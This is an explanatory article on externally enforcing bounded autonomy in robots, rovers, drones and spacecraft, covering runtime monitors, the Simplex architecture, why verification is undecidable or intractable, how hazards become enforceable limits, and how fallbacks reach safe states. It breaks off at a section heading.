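# External enforcement of bounded autonomy in robots and rovers: monitors, overrides and safe-state fallbacks

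## Why robots are bounded from outside rather than proved safe

In external enforcement of bounded autonomy, the main control software of a self-steering machine may choose any action within set limits. A small, separate monitoring program, or a person who can stop the machine, overrides that software when the machine is about to cross a limit. The automatic part is called runtime assurance. It keeps a system safe by checking and correcting it while it runs, instead of proving every part correct beforehand. Versions exist for aircraft, cars, robot arms and spacecraft.

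*Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niz, Andersson and Moreno, describes a laboratory test in which a Parrot minidrone must stay inside an invisible rectangular fence. A person flies the drone with an Xbox game controller through a laptop, while six cameras track reflective dots on top of it. The person and the steering software together make up the primary controller, the capable but unverified controller that normally runs the robot. De Niz and his co-authors point out that a human pilot is as hard to model in advance as a machine-learning program, so the person is a fair substitute for one. A separate, simpler component called the monitor compares each command with the drone's position. Commands that keep the drone inside the fence pass through unchanged. When a command would take it outside, a fallback controller supplies a safe command instead, such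 as hovering. Hovering inside the fence is the drone's safe state, a condition it can stay in without causing harm, at least until the battery runs low.

External enforcement works only if the primary controller cannot reach the motors except through the monitor. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor and the fallback controller, not the rest of the software. The alternative is to verify the primary controller once, before the robot is switched on, and do without the monitor and fallback. No general method can exist for some versions of that task, and the methods that exist for others take far too long.

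### Questions that no algorithm can settle

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property. This result, known as Rice's theorem, applies to any property that concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, provided that some programs have it and others lack it.

No checker can tell, for every control program, whether it will ever release the brakes. For any program P, one could write a controller that holds the brakes while it runs P and releases them if P finishes. The checker's output for this controller would show whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine that for all programs. The theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. A robot's computer has finite memory, so in principle a checker could go through all its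 states, but a single kilobyte has 2^8192 of them, a number with 2,467 digits.

A robot's software switches between modes such as driving and braking, and within each mode the robot's position and speed change continuously. Computer scientists model this combination as a hybrid automaton, which has a finite set of modes and real-valued variables that follow some physical law in each mode. Safety is then a reachability problem, which asks whether the system can ever get from a permitted starting state to a bad one.

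Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues proved in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1998) that no algorithm can determine, for hybrid automata in general, whether an automaton with unlimited running time will reach a given state. Their proof makes a hybrid automaton simulate a two-counter machine, which can only count up, count down and test for zero, yet can carry out any computation. The simulation is possible because a real-valued variable has unlimited precision and can hold a counter of any size. Determining whether the automaton reaches a given state would then mean determining whether a program halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

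Ordinary clocks and one stopwatch are enough to make it undecidable whether an automaton can reach an unsafe state. A stopwatch here is a variable that either advances at a constant rate or stands still, such as a running total of a rover's driving time that freezes while the rover is parked. Henzinger and colleagues also found a sizeable class of automata for which the question is decidable, but among other requirements, a variable must be given a new value whenever its rate of change gets new bounds. A rover's position does not jump to a new value when the rover starts to brake, so the most natural model of the rover falls outside the class.

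### Questions that take too long

A much narrower question is whether one neural network, making one decision, could output a forbidden command for any sensor reading within a given range. The usual test case is a ReLU network, in which each artificial neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

Whether any sensor reading can make a neural network produce a bad output is decidable, and the problem is NP-complete. A proposed bad reading is easy to check, but every known method of finding one takes, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Sälzer and Lange (2021) show why in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. Each neuron is either on or off, and once the on-off pattern is fixed, the remaining problem is linear and a computer can solve it quickly. But 100 neurons have 2^100 patterns, about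 1.3 × 10^30, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. This is the worst case, and real verifiers discard most patterns without trying them and settle many practical cases. But *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that certifying the absence of bad outputs is coNP-hard (the mirror image of NP-hard) even for networks of only two layers.

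A robot's controller acts repeatedly, and each command moves the robot and so changes the next reading. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied how this repetition affects the difficulty of verification by feeding a network's output back in as its input, using networks only four neurons wide. If the number of steps is comparable to the size of the problem's description, finding a bad run stays NP-complete. If the step limit is written in binary, so that a few more digits allow a vastly longer run, the problem becomes NEXP-complete, which puts it provably beyond every polynomial-time method. With no step limit, it is undecidable. They name the verification of neural controllers in a closed loop as the main place where this matters. The difficulty depends on the number of steps, and making the network narrower does not reduce it.

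Verification remains hard when numbers are rounded, as they are on a real chip. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer found it to be PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as NP-complete, for networks that compute with fixed-width numbers.

### What testing would cost

If nobody can prove the controller safe, one might instead run the robot for long enough to show that it is safe, with the time needed depending on the target failure rate. Commercial aviation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) puts at one in a billion flight hours.

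Assume that failures strike at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through T hours without one is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a robot failing at rate λ would have had only a 5% chance of managing it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

For λ = 10⁻⁹ this comes to about 3 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would need 3 million hours each, or about 342 years, and a single failure in that time would invalidate the result. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same rule of thumb, with a factor of 4.6 instead of 3 for 99% confidence, which would take the fleet about 525 years.

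| Failure rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Time for 1,000 robots running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| below 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342 years |

Testing is still useful, then. In under two weeks, a fleet can demonstrate a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, which may be enough for a slow robot that can at worst scuff a wall. The aviation figure is a demanding standard for a floor-cleaning robot.

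The hours in the table are optimistic. According to Ladkin, the formula applies only if the testers noticed every failure, the chance of failure does not depend on what happened before, and future use presents exactly the same distribution of inputs as the test did. He describes a developer who assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Moving a robot to a new building arguably breaks the condition on inputs, and updating its software arguably resets the count of hours to zero. Simulated hours cost less, but they count only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the inputs of the real site.

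Finding and fixing bugs along the way does not make the approach workable. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* extrapolates failure data from an earlier experiment. One of the programs would have needed 23 bugs removed to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, and the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

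### What the results leave open

It may still be possible to prove a particular robot safe, because Rice's theorem and the hybrid-automata result rule out only a method that works on every member of a class.

Mitsch and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used the theorem prover KeYmaera to produce several safety proofs for modelled ground robots, covering both stationary and moving obstacles. The robots steer by the dynamic window approach, a standard method of picking a speed and a curve that avoid obstacles. With moving obstacles the guarantee has to be weaker, because a robot cannot prevent one from running into it. One version, passive safety, is that the robot will be stationary if a collision happens.

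A theorem prover can handle undecidable problems because a person supplies the key idea, typically an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The proof then covers unlimited time without listing any states. Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) note in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* that such proofs take human effort, that the effort grows with the model, and that existing proofs about vehicles therefore avoid sophisticated models.

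The gap between model and world also limits what can be proved. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster show that software can exhaustively check a robot's high-level decision-maker, because that component usually chooses among a limited number of discrete situations. But they verify only that it never picks an option it believes to be unsafe. They don't prove that the option will be safe in practice, since, as they write, "We can never have a precise model of the 'real world'".

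Undecidability is therefore probably a weaker argument for external enforcement than the effort of verifying a complex controller and repeating the proof whenever it changes. Undecidability rules out a universal verifier, which nobody building a single robot needs. But engineers retrain learned controllers and rewrite hand-written ones, and each new version needs a new proof. Hobbs et al. observe that verifying the monitor and the fallback gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and doesn't have to be repeated when that controller changes.

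### Why one check at a time is easier

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a robot's constraint set from its safe set. The constraint set contains every state in which the robot is breaking no limit at that moment. The safe set is the part of the constraint set from which the fallback controller can keep the robot within every limit from then on. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is in the constraint set. It is outside the safe set because it will reach the wall in about 14 milliseconds and no brakes can prevent that.

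Computing the whole safe set in advance can be intractable for a complicated robot, but a monitor only has to check one state at a time. In each control cycle, it can start from the robot's current state, simulate the proposed command for one cycle followed by the fallback manoeuvre, and check that the robot breaks no limit on the way and ends in a safe state. Simulating a two-second stop in steps of a hundredth of a second takes about 200 updates. If a neural network proposes the commands, the monitor needs only the latest command and does not have to model the network.

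A two-second simulation can support the conclusion that a robot will stay safe indefinitely, because a robot standing still in a clear place can remain there. If the check succeeds, the robot carries out the command and arrives in a state from which the fallback manoeuvre still works. If the check fails, the manoeuvre that passed in the previous cycle is still available. Hobbs and her co-authors caution that a simulation that looks only at sampled instants can miss a violation between them, and that the forecast gets less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

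Unlike an exact verifier, a monitor can also be allowed to err on the side of caution. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one whose "safe" verdicts are always right and whose "unsafe" verdicts are sometimes wrong. If such a monitor cannot establish that an action is safe, the robot brakes. This can cause nuisance trips, interventions when the robot was in no danger. Lin and colleagues put a monitor with a machine-checked proof on a simulated racing car steered by a neural network. Small disturbances made it difficult for the car to satisfy the monitor all the time, and a cautious fallback that slowed the car at each small violation would have spoiled the driving. They therefore allowed minor violations as long as a second, short-range calculation found no collision ahead.

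In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), the computer scientist Lui Sha imagines a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one that has been verified. The fast program may rearrange the list but not add or delete anything, and a single pass through the result then checks whether it is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program is used instead. The list always comes out right, however the unverified program rearranges it. With a robot, there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct, so the monitor checks whether the robot could still recover after carrying it out.

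Sha's timer matters as much as his check. The drone's monitor ran on a general-purpose logic solver, which was sometimes late, and de Niz and colleagues never obtained a guaranteed upper limit on how long it would take. When it was late, a second piece of verified code, which runs just before the deadline and makes the drone hover, kept the drone inside the fence.

### Where the design comes from and who uses it

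The Simplex architecture combines an unverified primary controller, a verified fallback and a switch between them. It was designed to address a problem with upgrading industrial software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose managers refused a proven improvement because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to change it had stopped production. Redundant computers that vote did not help with such upgrades, because a new version on a minority of them has no effect and a faulty new version on the majority brings the system down. Sha's team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute instead allowed the old and new controllers to produce different outputs, so long as both met the same safety requirements. They first built the architecture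 for feedback control and radar systems. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated it on a process for making semiconductors. Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) turned the upgrade technique into a general principle, which Crenshaw (2008) summed up as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other.

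Aviation has the clearest examples in service. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller derived from the older 747's. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. On the F-16 fighter, the pilot is the primary controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service since late 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

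It is harder to say how widely robots carried such monitors in 2025 and 2026, because firm figures are lacking. Hobbs and colleagues called runtime assurance "the dominant approach" then emerging for real-world autonomous systems, and listed uses from road vehicles and walking robots to spacecraft. However, they work on the technique themselves, and their list mixes research with products. They also warn that using a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller. Researchers have continued to support the idea as controllers have changed. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues from a dozen universities and the self-driving software company TIER IV consider robots that use large language and vision models. They write that direct formal verification of such models faces severe problems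 of scale. Their proposed design has a Simplex layer at the bottom, with a learned controller, a monitor and a verified safe controller. The paper is a research agenda, and most of the robots it describes have not yet been built.

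## Turning hazards into limits a monitor can enforce

A monitor can only enforce limits written precisely enough for a program to check. Testers at Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center spent ten years sending corrupted messages to more than 25 autonomous systems. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues report in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (2021) that most of these systems had no testable safety specification in their design documents. The paper lists 75 bugs in nine systems. The testers found about half of them only because they checked limits such as a maximum speed, as well as watching for crashes. In the one mature system with a concrete specification, an unmanned ground vehicle, they found 22 of the 27 bugs only through such checks.

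### From hazard to limit

Engineers first list the hazards, the ways the robot could cause harm, and restate each as something that must never happen. For each, they look for a quantity that the robot can measure and that changes before the harm occurs. They set a limit on that quantity, with a margin for error, and name the action that keeps the robot from crossing it.

Suppose a rover tips over at a tilt of 35 degrees. Its tilt sensor is accurate to within 2 degrees, a wheel climbing a stone can add 5 degrees without warning, and the tilt can grow by another 3 degrees while the rover comes to a halt. The monitor therefore stops the rover at a limit of 35 − 2 − 5 − 3 = 25 degrees. Adding up the worst cases is cautious, since they will rarely coincide, and it will cause unnecessary stops on steep ground. For collisions, the largest part of the margin is usually the stopping distance, which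 depends on speed.

| Must never happen | What the robot measures | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rover tips over | Tilt | 25 degrees | Stop driving |
| The rover drives into an obstacle | Sonar distance | 20 sonar units | Block forward commands |
| The arm hits the robot's own body | Joint angles | Slightly enlarged outlines of arm and body may not overlap | Freeze the arm |
| The battery runs out away from base | Charge and distance from base | Energy for the return trip plus 20% | Refuse to go further out |
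| A car hits the robot on a road crossing | Gap in the traffic | 8 seconds | Stay at the kerb |

Zizyte and colleagues told the developers of an assistance robot that a bad input could drive the robot's arm into its body. The developers did not fix the bug, and the robot later damaged the tool at the end of its arm beyond repair.

Even a speed limit is easy to get wrong. In several of the systems, the testers got past the limit by sending a negative speed or NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). A check that blocks any speed above 5 metres per second lets −10 through, because −10 is less than 5. It also lets NaN through, because the comparison NaN > 5 is false. The drone software ArduPilot exceeded its limit in normal operation, when each component of the velocity was within the limit but the overall speed was not. For example, a drone moving north at 4 metres per second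 and east at 4 is travelling at about 5.7, which would exceed a limit of 5.

A limit that has to suit every site tends to be too loose for some of them. In *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, Ammann (1994) turned the hazard of colliding traffic into the rule that at least one of any two conflicting directions must have a red light. Timing rules then give drivers time to stop and clear the junction. The standard hardware safety device accepts any changeover longer than 2.6 seconds, because it has to work at every junction. If a traffic engineer has specified 4 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of red in all directions, a faulty 5-second changeover passes the hardware check even though that junction needs 6 seconds. Ammann therefore proposed a second check inside the controller, which has the figures for its own junction. A rover's speed limit for dry concrete may likewise be wrong for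 wet grass.

A monitor enforces a limit just as reliably when the limit is wrong, and experience from spacecraft suggests that wrong requirements are more common than coding errors. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, cites a study of 197 potentially serious faults that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Only three were coding errors, and the other 194 came from the specifications of functions and interfaces.

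### One requirement from sentence to formula

The software company AdaCore built a small demonstration rover with two motors and a sonar on a mast. AdaCore's *Let’s Write a Safety Monitor for a Mars Rover!* (2025) starts from the requirement that the rover must not drive straight forward when an obstacle is closer than a safety threshold. The program has access to the last sonar distance d, the current turn setting and the power of each motor, where a positive number means forward. With a threshold of 20, the sentence becomes:

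(d < 20 and turn = straight) → (left ≤ 0 and right ≤ 0)

The arrow means that if the first part is true, the second must be too. With an obstacle at 15, the wheels straight and both motors at 100, the formula is false and the rover is violating the limit.

The formula describes a single instant. Temporal logic adds symbols for time, including □, which means "at every instant from now on", and ◇, which means "at some instant, now or later". Putting □ in front of the formula turns it into a requirement on the whole run. Abate, Feron and Coogan, in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe how to build a monitor automatically from such a requirement. The monitor detects bad prefixes. A bad prefix is a finite stretch of behaviour that violates the requirement however the run continues. For the rover, any stretch containing a forbidden instant is a bad prefix.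 Until one occurs, the verdict is "inconclusive". It can never become "satisfied", because the rover could still break the rule later.

The first wording permits the rover to drive into a wall along a curve or in reverse. Turning is probably exempt because a rover facing a wall must turn to get away, but the exemption covers forward curves as well as turns on the spot. AdaCore also concedes that an obstacle could roll into the rover's path, the motors could jam at full power, or the sonar could fail to detect something. The requirement is really that the rover will not try to drive straight at an obstacle it has detected.

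There is another gap, in the word "last". If the software stops reading the sonar while d is 50, d stays at 50 and the formula stays true all the way into the wall. In autonomous mode the mast also swings from side to side as the rover drives, so the last reading may have come from off to one side. A better version would be:

□((d < 20 or the reading is older than 0.1 seconds) → no forward motion)

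Here d would have to be the shortest distance in the current direction of travel, and "forward motion" would include forward curves but not turning on the spot. The 0.1-second limit follows a rule of thumb from Zizyte and colleagues, who suggest treating a gap of three times the longest normal interval as a fault when nobody has specified a limit. The rover's remote-control program pauses for 30 milliseconds between readings, and three times that is roughly 0.1 seconds.

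AdaCore used SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language with a built-in prover, to check the program against the original formula in advance instead of installing a separate monitor. The proof failed at first in the remote-control mode, which changed the motor settings only when a new command differed from the previous one. The previous command started out as "none", so if the rover was already heading for a wall when this mode took over and the operator pressed nothing, the motors kept running. This could not happen in the demonstration, because the autonomous mode stopped the motors before handing over, but nobody had documented that the remote-control mode depended on that. AdaCore changed the starting value so that the first command always counts as new.

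The finished proof also has a gap. In autonomous mode, the rover drives forward until a reading falls below 30, but the code does not guarantee that this reading will still be above 20. AdaCore therefore proved the formula only for the points before and after that stretch of driving. A monitor that evaluated the formula in every control cycle would cover the stretch as well.

### What a monitor can enforce by forbidding

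Computer security had a similar design before robotics did. A security kernel is a small component that every request for data must pass through, so the rest of the software does not have to be trusted. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether a kernel could also guarantee safety. He concluded that it can rule out certain faults of commission, in which the system does something forbidden, but not faults of omission, in which the system fails to do something necessary.

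Rushby later explained that this is because a kernel can influence the rest of the software only through what it withholds. If every motor command passes through the kernel and the kernel blocks forward power near obstacles, no bug elsewhere can drive the rover forward. But blocking commands cannot make a program issue the right one, so a kernel can keep a robot arm from opening its gripper before it reaches the table but cannot ensure that the arm gets there.

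Ammann draws two conditions from Rushby's argument. The rule may refer only to things the kernel controls, and no sequence of operations outside the kernel may be able to break it. "The rover is never within 20 units of an obstacle" fails both, because somebody can put a box in front of a parked rover. "The rover never receives forward power when the last reading is below 20" comes closer, but a new reading can still break it if the motors are already running. One remedy is to have each motor command expire after one control cycle, so that the kernel only has to refuse the next command.

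In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved a more general result about all mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and halt it just before a violation. Such a mechanism has information only about the current run so far, and must halt any violating run after a finite number of steps. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, requirements whose violations can always be detected within a finite stretch of behaviour. "Never drive forward near an obstacle" is a safety property, but "eventually return to base" is not, because however long the rover has been away, it might still come back.

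A monitor can enforce a limit only if it is a safety property, but some safety properties still can't be enforced. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. In one of its examples, a system must refuse logins for three time units after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by blocking logins. In another, the system must answer every request within three time units. A breach of that rule also shows in finite time, but a monitor can't prevent it because it can't block the clock tick that completes the breach.

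The same distinction applies to robots. A monitor can enforce "Do not drive for three seconds after the bumper touches something" by blocking commands. Blocking is not enough to enforce "Come to a full stop within two seconds of the emergency brake engaging", an example from Zizyte and colleagues, because a robot can keep rolling after its program halts. The monitor has to apply the brakes, and the brakes have to be strong enough. Like the car two feet from the wall, a robot can also be unable to avoid breaking a limit before it has broken any, so Abate and colleagues let a command through only if there is a known way back into the safe set.

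Under Schneider's analysis, monitors that only forbid actions can run side by side and together enforce all their rules, so each hazard can have its own small monitor. This no longer holds if monitors also issue commands, because one may command the robot to stop while another commands it to keep moving. The analysis also shows that a stricter rule enforces any looser rule it contains, but the stricter rule forbids some harmless behaviour. For example, forbidding a rover to move at all would satisfy AdaCore's formula.

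### When doing nothing is the hazard

A delivery robot moving at 1.4 metres per second takes 5 seconds to cross a road 7 metres wide. If it stops halfway, a car may hit it. "Never spend more than 8 seconds on the road" is a safety property, but blocking the robot's commands while it is crossing would keep it on the road.

The limit can often be moved to an earlier decision that the monitor can block, which turns a fault of omission into a fault of commission. For example, the robot may leave the kerb only if the gap in the traffic is at least 8 seconds, which covers the 5-second crossing and a 3-second margin. Rushby describes a similar technique in the protection software of a nuclear reactor. The safer design marks every measurement as dangerous at the start and clears each one only after checking it, so if the program stalls, the reactor shuts down unnecessarily. If the program instead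 marked every measurement as normal and then looked for dangerous ones, stalling halfway could make it miss an alarm.

The kerb rule does not help if the primary controller freezes in the middle of the road. In that case, the monitor itself has to act. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others on its behalf. They proved that such monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some requirements that something must eventually happen. These monitors can also hold an action back until later events show that it is acceptable. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* applies the idea to networks of industrial controllers that an attacker may have corrupted. Its monitors correct or suppress wrong actions, and issue the right ones themselves when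 a controller fails to.

These results transfer to robots only in part, because a monitor cannot stop an approaching car or add grip to an icy road. A monitor can safely delay a command to open the gripper until a camera confirms that the table is there, but delaying a braking command by a second might cause harm. A monitor that can drive a robot off a road also needs to detect obstacles and steer around them, which makes it much harder to verify than one that only refuses commands. It is probably better to turn a hazard of inaction into a limit on an earlier action where possible.

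### Requirements that need another method

Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, gave a simulated version of NASA's Curiosity rover a program that makes its own decisions. The rover patrols three waypoints, A, B and C. It has to skip any waypoint with high radiation and keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind. One of the requirements was:

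□(the rover sets off for A → ◇ the rover believes it is at A)

No monitor could report a breach of the requirement that the rover eventually arrive, because it might still do so. The researchers checked this requirement before the run with a model checker, a program that goes through every state the decision-making software can reach. Like the proofs by Fisher and colleagues, this check covers only what the rover believes. Adding a deadline, such as ten minutes, would let a monitor detect a late arrival but not prevent one.

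Other components needed different tools. The program verifier Dafny proved that the rover takes no action until its wheels, arm and mast are ready, and that it is never at B while radiation there is high. A third method, which models programs as exchanges of messages, checked that each command reaches the right component and eventually gets a reply.

The runtime monitors instead checked the assumptions behind the proofs. The Dafny model assumes, for instance, that wind and radiation readings are never negative, and that conditions are fine if both are below 5. Cardoso and colleagues placed monitors between the rover's software components to check these assumptions against the actual messages. A proof about B would also need an assumption about how radiation changes, because if it rose while the rover was parked there, there would be no command to block. The study is a demonstration in simulation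 that leaves out battery power and does not measure how many faults each method would catch.

### Limits on the whole mission

A command can be safe now and still make the task impossible. A monitor can therefore enforce "return before the battery runs out" by blocking any command that would leave too little energy for the trip back plus a reserve. Suppose a rover uses 0.1 watt-hours per metre and is 600 metres from base with 90 watt-hours left. The trip back takes 60 watt-hours, or 72 with a 20% reserve. If the rover drives another 50 metres out, it will have 85 left and need 78, so the monitor can accept the command. If it drives another 100 metres out, it will have 80 left and need 84, so the monitor should refuse the command even though nothing dangerous would happen on those 100 metres.

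*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested limits of this kind in a driving simulator. Each mission had checkpoints to visit, a goal, restricted zones (similar to the keep-out zones on the Perseverance rover's maps) and a fuel budget. The researchers injected faults into the high-level commands, so that the car would drive normally but skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or waste fuel. Their monitor simulates each command several steps ahead and rejects it if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete the mission. They compared six set-ups, with 108 runs each.

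| Set-up | Missions completed | Runs entering a restricted zone | Mission faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 31% | 0% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety only | 44% | 31% | 0% |
| Monitor for mission rules, without looking ahead | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Monitor for driving safety and mission, looking ahead | 73% | 15% | 59% |

The zero for the driving-safety monitor follows from its design, since it had no information about checkpoints or fuel. In the third row, a monitor that checked only the current state detected many of the faults but did not increase the number of missions completed, apparently because it intervened too late. With one or two steps of lookahead, the monitor completed just over half the missions and triggered the fallback about 16 times per run. With four steps, it completed 72% and triggered the fallback about 5 times per run. Looking further ahead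 brought almost no gain. In a smaller test with a learned controller, using 36 runs per set-up, the full monitor raised completion from 28% to 75%.

Tsai and Hariri also measured how often the monitor rejected good commands when there was no fault. The rate ranged from 1% to 11% depending on the number of steps, with no clear pattern. The completion rates in that test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six runs per setting. That would be too few to show which setting is best.

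Thirty runs with the full monitor failed. The fallback intervened in all of them, and 24 involved a driving-safety failure. Late or missing detection contributed to only 9. The fallback could slow the car and keep it in its lane, but it could not plan a new route to a missed checkpoint and often could not keep the car safe in dense traffic.

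## Choosing a safe state and a fallback that reaches it

As Tsai and Hariri's failed runs show, handing control to a fallback helps only if it leads somewhere safe.

A safe state has to meet three conditions. The robot must be able to remain in it safely until help arrives. The fallback controller must be able to reach it from every state in which the monitor might trigger the fallback. Nobody may be harmed on the way there. For a delivery robot, stopping on a wide pavement meets all three. If it stops halfway across a road, it can't safely remain there, and if it can only get to the pavement by reversing past a pedestrian, it may hurt somebody on the way.

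A robot must be able to remain in its safe state until someone can recover it. Hovering is a safe state for a drone with four minutes of charge left if its operator can land it within two minutes, but not if a technician has to drive half an hour to reach it.

The choice of fallback also determines how freely the robot may move before the fallback takes over. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, the size and shape of the safe set depend on the fallback controller. A rover travelling at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop if its fallback brakes at 1 metre per second squared, but only half a metre if it brakes four times as hard. The monitor therefore has to keep the rover further from walls with the gentler fallback, though the harder one may tip the rover over or throw off its load.

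### Machines that cannot stand still

For a wheeled robot on level ground, the best safe state is usually standing still. The robot can stop in a second or two, and spring-applied brakes, which engage when the power fails, will hold it there without any software.

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up, so a common fallback is a loiter circle, a steady turn over one place. The radius of the circle is v²/(g tan φ), where v is the speed, g the acceleration of gravity and φ the angle of bank. A small drone flying at 25 metres per second and banking at 30 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 110 metres, so it needs a clear space at least 220 metres wide. It also needs position data to correct for wind, because a wind of 10 metres per second would carry an uncorrected circle 600 metres downwind every minute. The circle is safe only while the fuel lasts, so a landing has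 to follow. The F-16's automatic recovery ends in a climb that the aircraft can keep up for an even shorter time, which is enough only because the pilot usually regains consciousness and takes over.

A spacecraft inspecting a satellite cannot simply brake either, because every engine burn puts it on a new orbit. Its safe state is an orbit that stays clear of the satellite without further burns. Mission planners have to make sure the spacecraft can reach such an orbit with its remaining fuel at every point in the inspection. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere and other small disturbances gradually change the orbit, so planners also have to calculate how long it will stay clear.

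When a spacecraft develops a fault and there is nothing nearby for it to hit, it usually goes into safe mode. The onboard computer switches off the science instruments and everything else it can spare. It keeps the heating and cooling, the radio receiver and the attitude control, which orients the spacecraft, running. Attitude control comes first, because a tumbling spacecraft can quickly overheat, freeze or drain its battery. The computer points the solar panels at the Sun and waits for commands through an antenna that works in almost any direction, since a faulty spacecraft may be unable to aim a narrow beam at Earth. Recovery takes from a few hours to several weeks.

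A spacecraft usually enters safe mode because a component has failed or a measurement is far outside its normal range. A cosmic ray can also trigger safe mode by corrupting a signal in the electronics. Some spacecraft also enter it after a long silence from Earth, because their own receiver may be faulty.

Safe mode can itself lead to the loss of a spacecraft. Mars Global Surveyor entered safe mode in November 2006 facing the wrong way, and the Sun overheated and destroyed its batteries. The Opportunity rover entered safe mode in June 2018, when a dust storm on Mars blocked almost all the sunlight. Its solar panels could not charge the batteries enough to run even the few systems still on, and it did not respond to any of the more than 1,000 signals NASA sent afterwards. Mission controllers can suppress safe mode when stopping would be worse than continuing, as when the Cassini probe arrived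 at Saturn. The probe had to fire its engine to enter orbit, and interrupting the burn would have meant losing most of the mission anyway.

### Cutting the power or keeping it on

For the same choice in industrial machines, the international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which differ in whether and when the motors lose power. The typical uses in the table are the ones Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, gives for its own products.

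| Stop category | What happens | Typical use | When it is the dangerous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | The arm exceeds a safety limit or has a fault | The machine needs power to stay upright, hold a load or keep to its path |
| 1 | Controlled stop, then power goes off | Emergency stop | The controller that does the braking is at fault, or the stop takes too long |
| 2 | Controlled stop, power stays on | Somebody enters the guarded area | A fault restarts the motors while somebody is within reach |

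A Category 0 stop can be dangerous because cutting the power does not stop the arm's movement. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that the joints keep turning through inertia, so the brakes have to engage at the same moment. Each joint then brakes as fast as it can, and according to Universal Robots' *Glossary* the arm may leave its programmed path. It could then hit a person's hand that it would otherwise have passed safely above.

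In a category 1 stop the arm stays on its path, but the braking depends on the control system. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes this controlled braking as "not safety-relevant", so the part to rely on is the power cut at the end. Suppose an arm moves at 1.5 metres per second and the power goes off one second after the stop command. If the control system slows the arm at 3 metres per second squared, the arm stops in half a second and travels about 38 centimetres. If the control system fails to slow it, the arm travels 1.5 metres before the power goes off, so people have to be kept further away than the normal stopping distance suggests.

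Suppliers disagree about when to use category 2 stops. The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* states that they may be used only to change operating mode, not in response to danger, whereas Universal Robots uses them when somebody trips a safeguard. The difference probably depends on whether a separate safety function checks that the arm stays still and cuts the power if it moves.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

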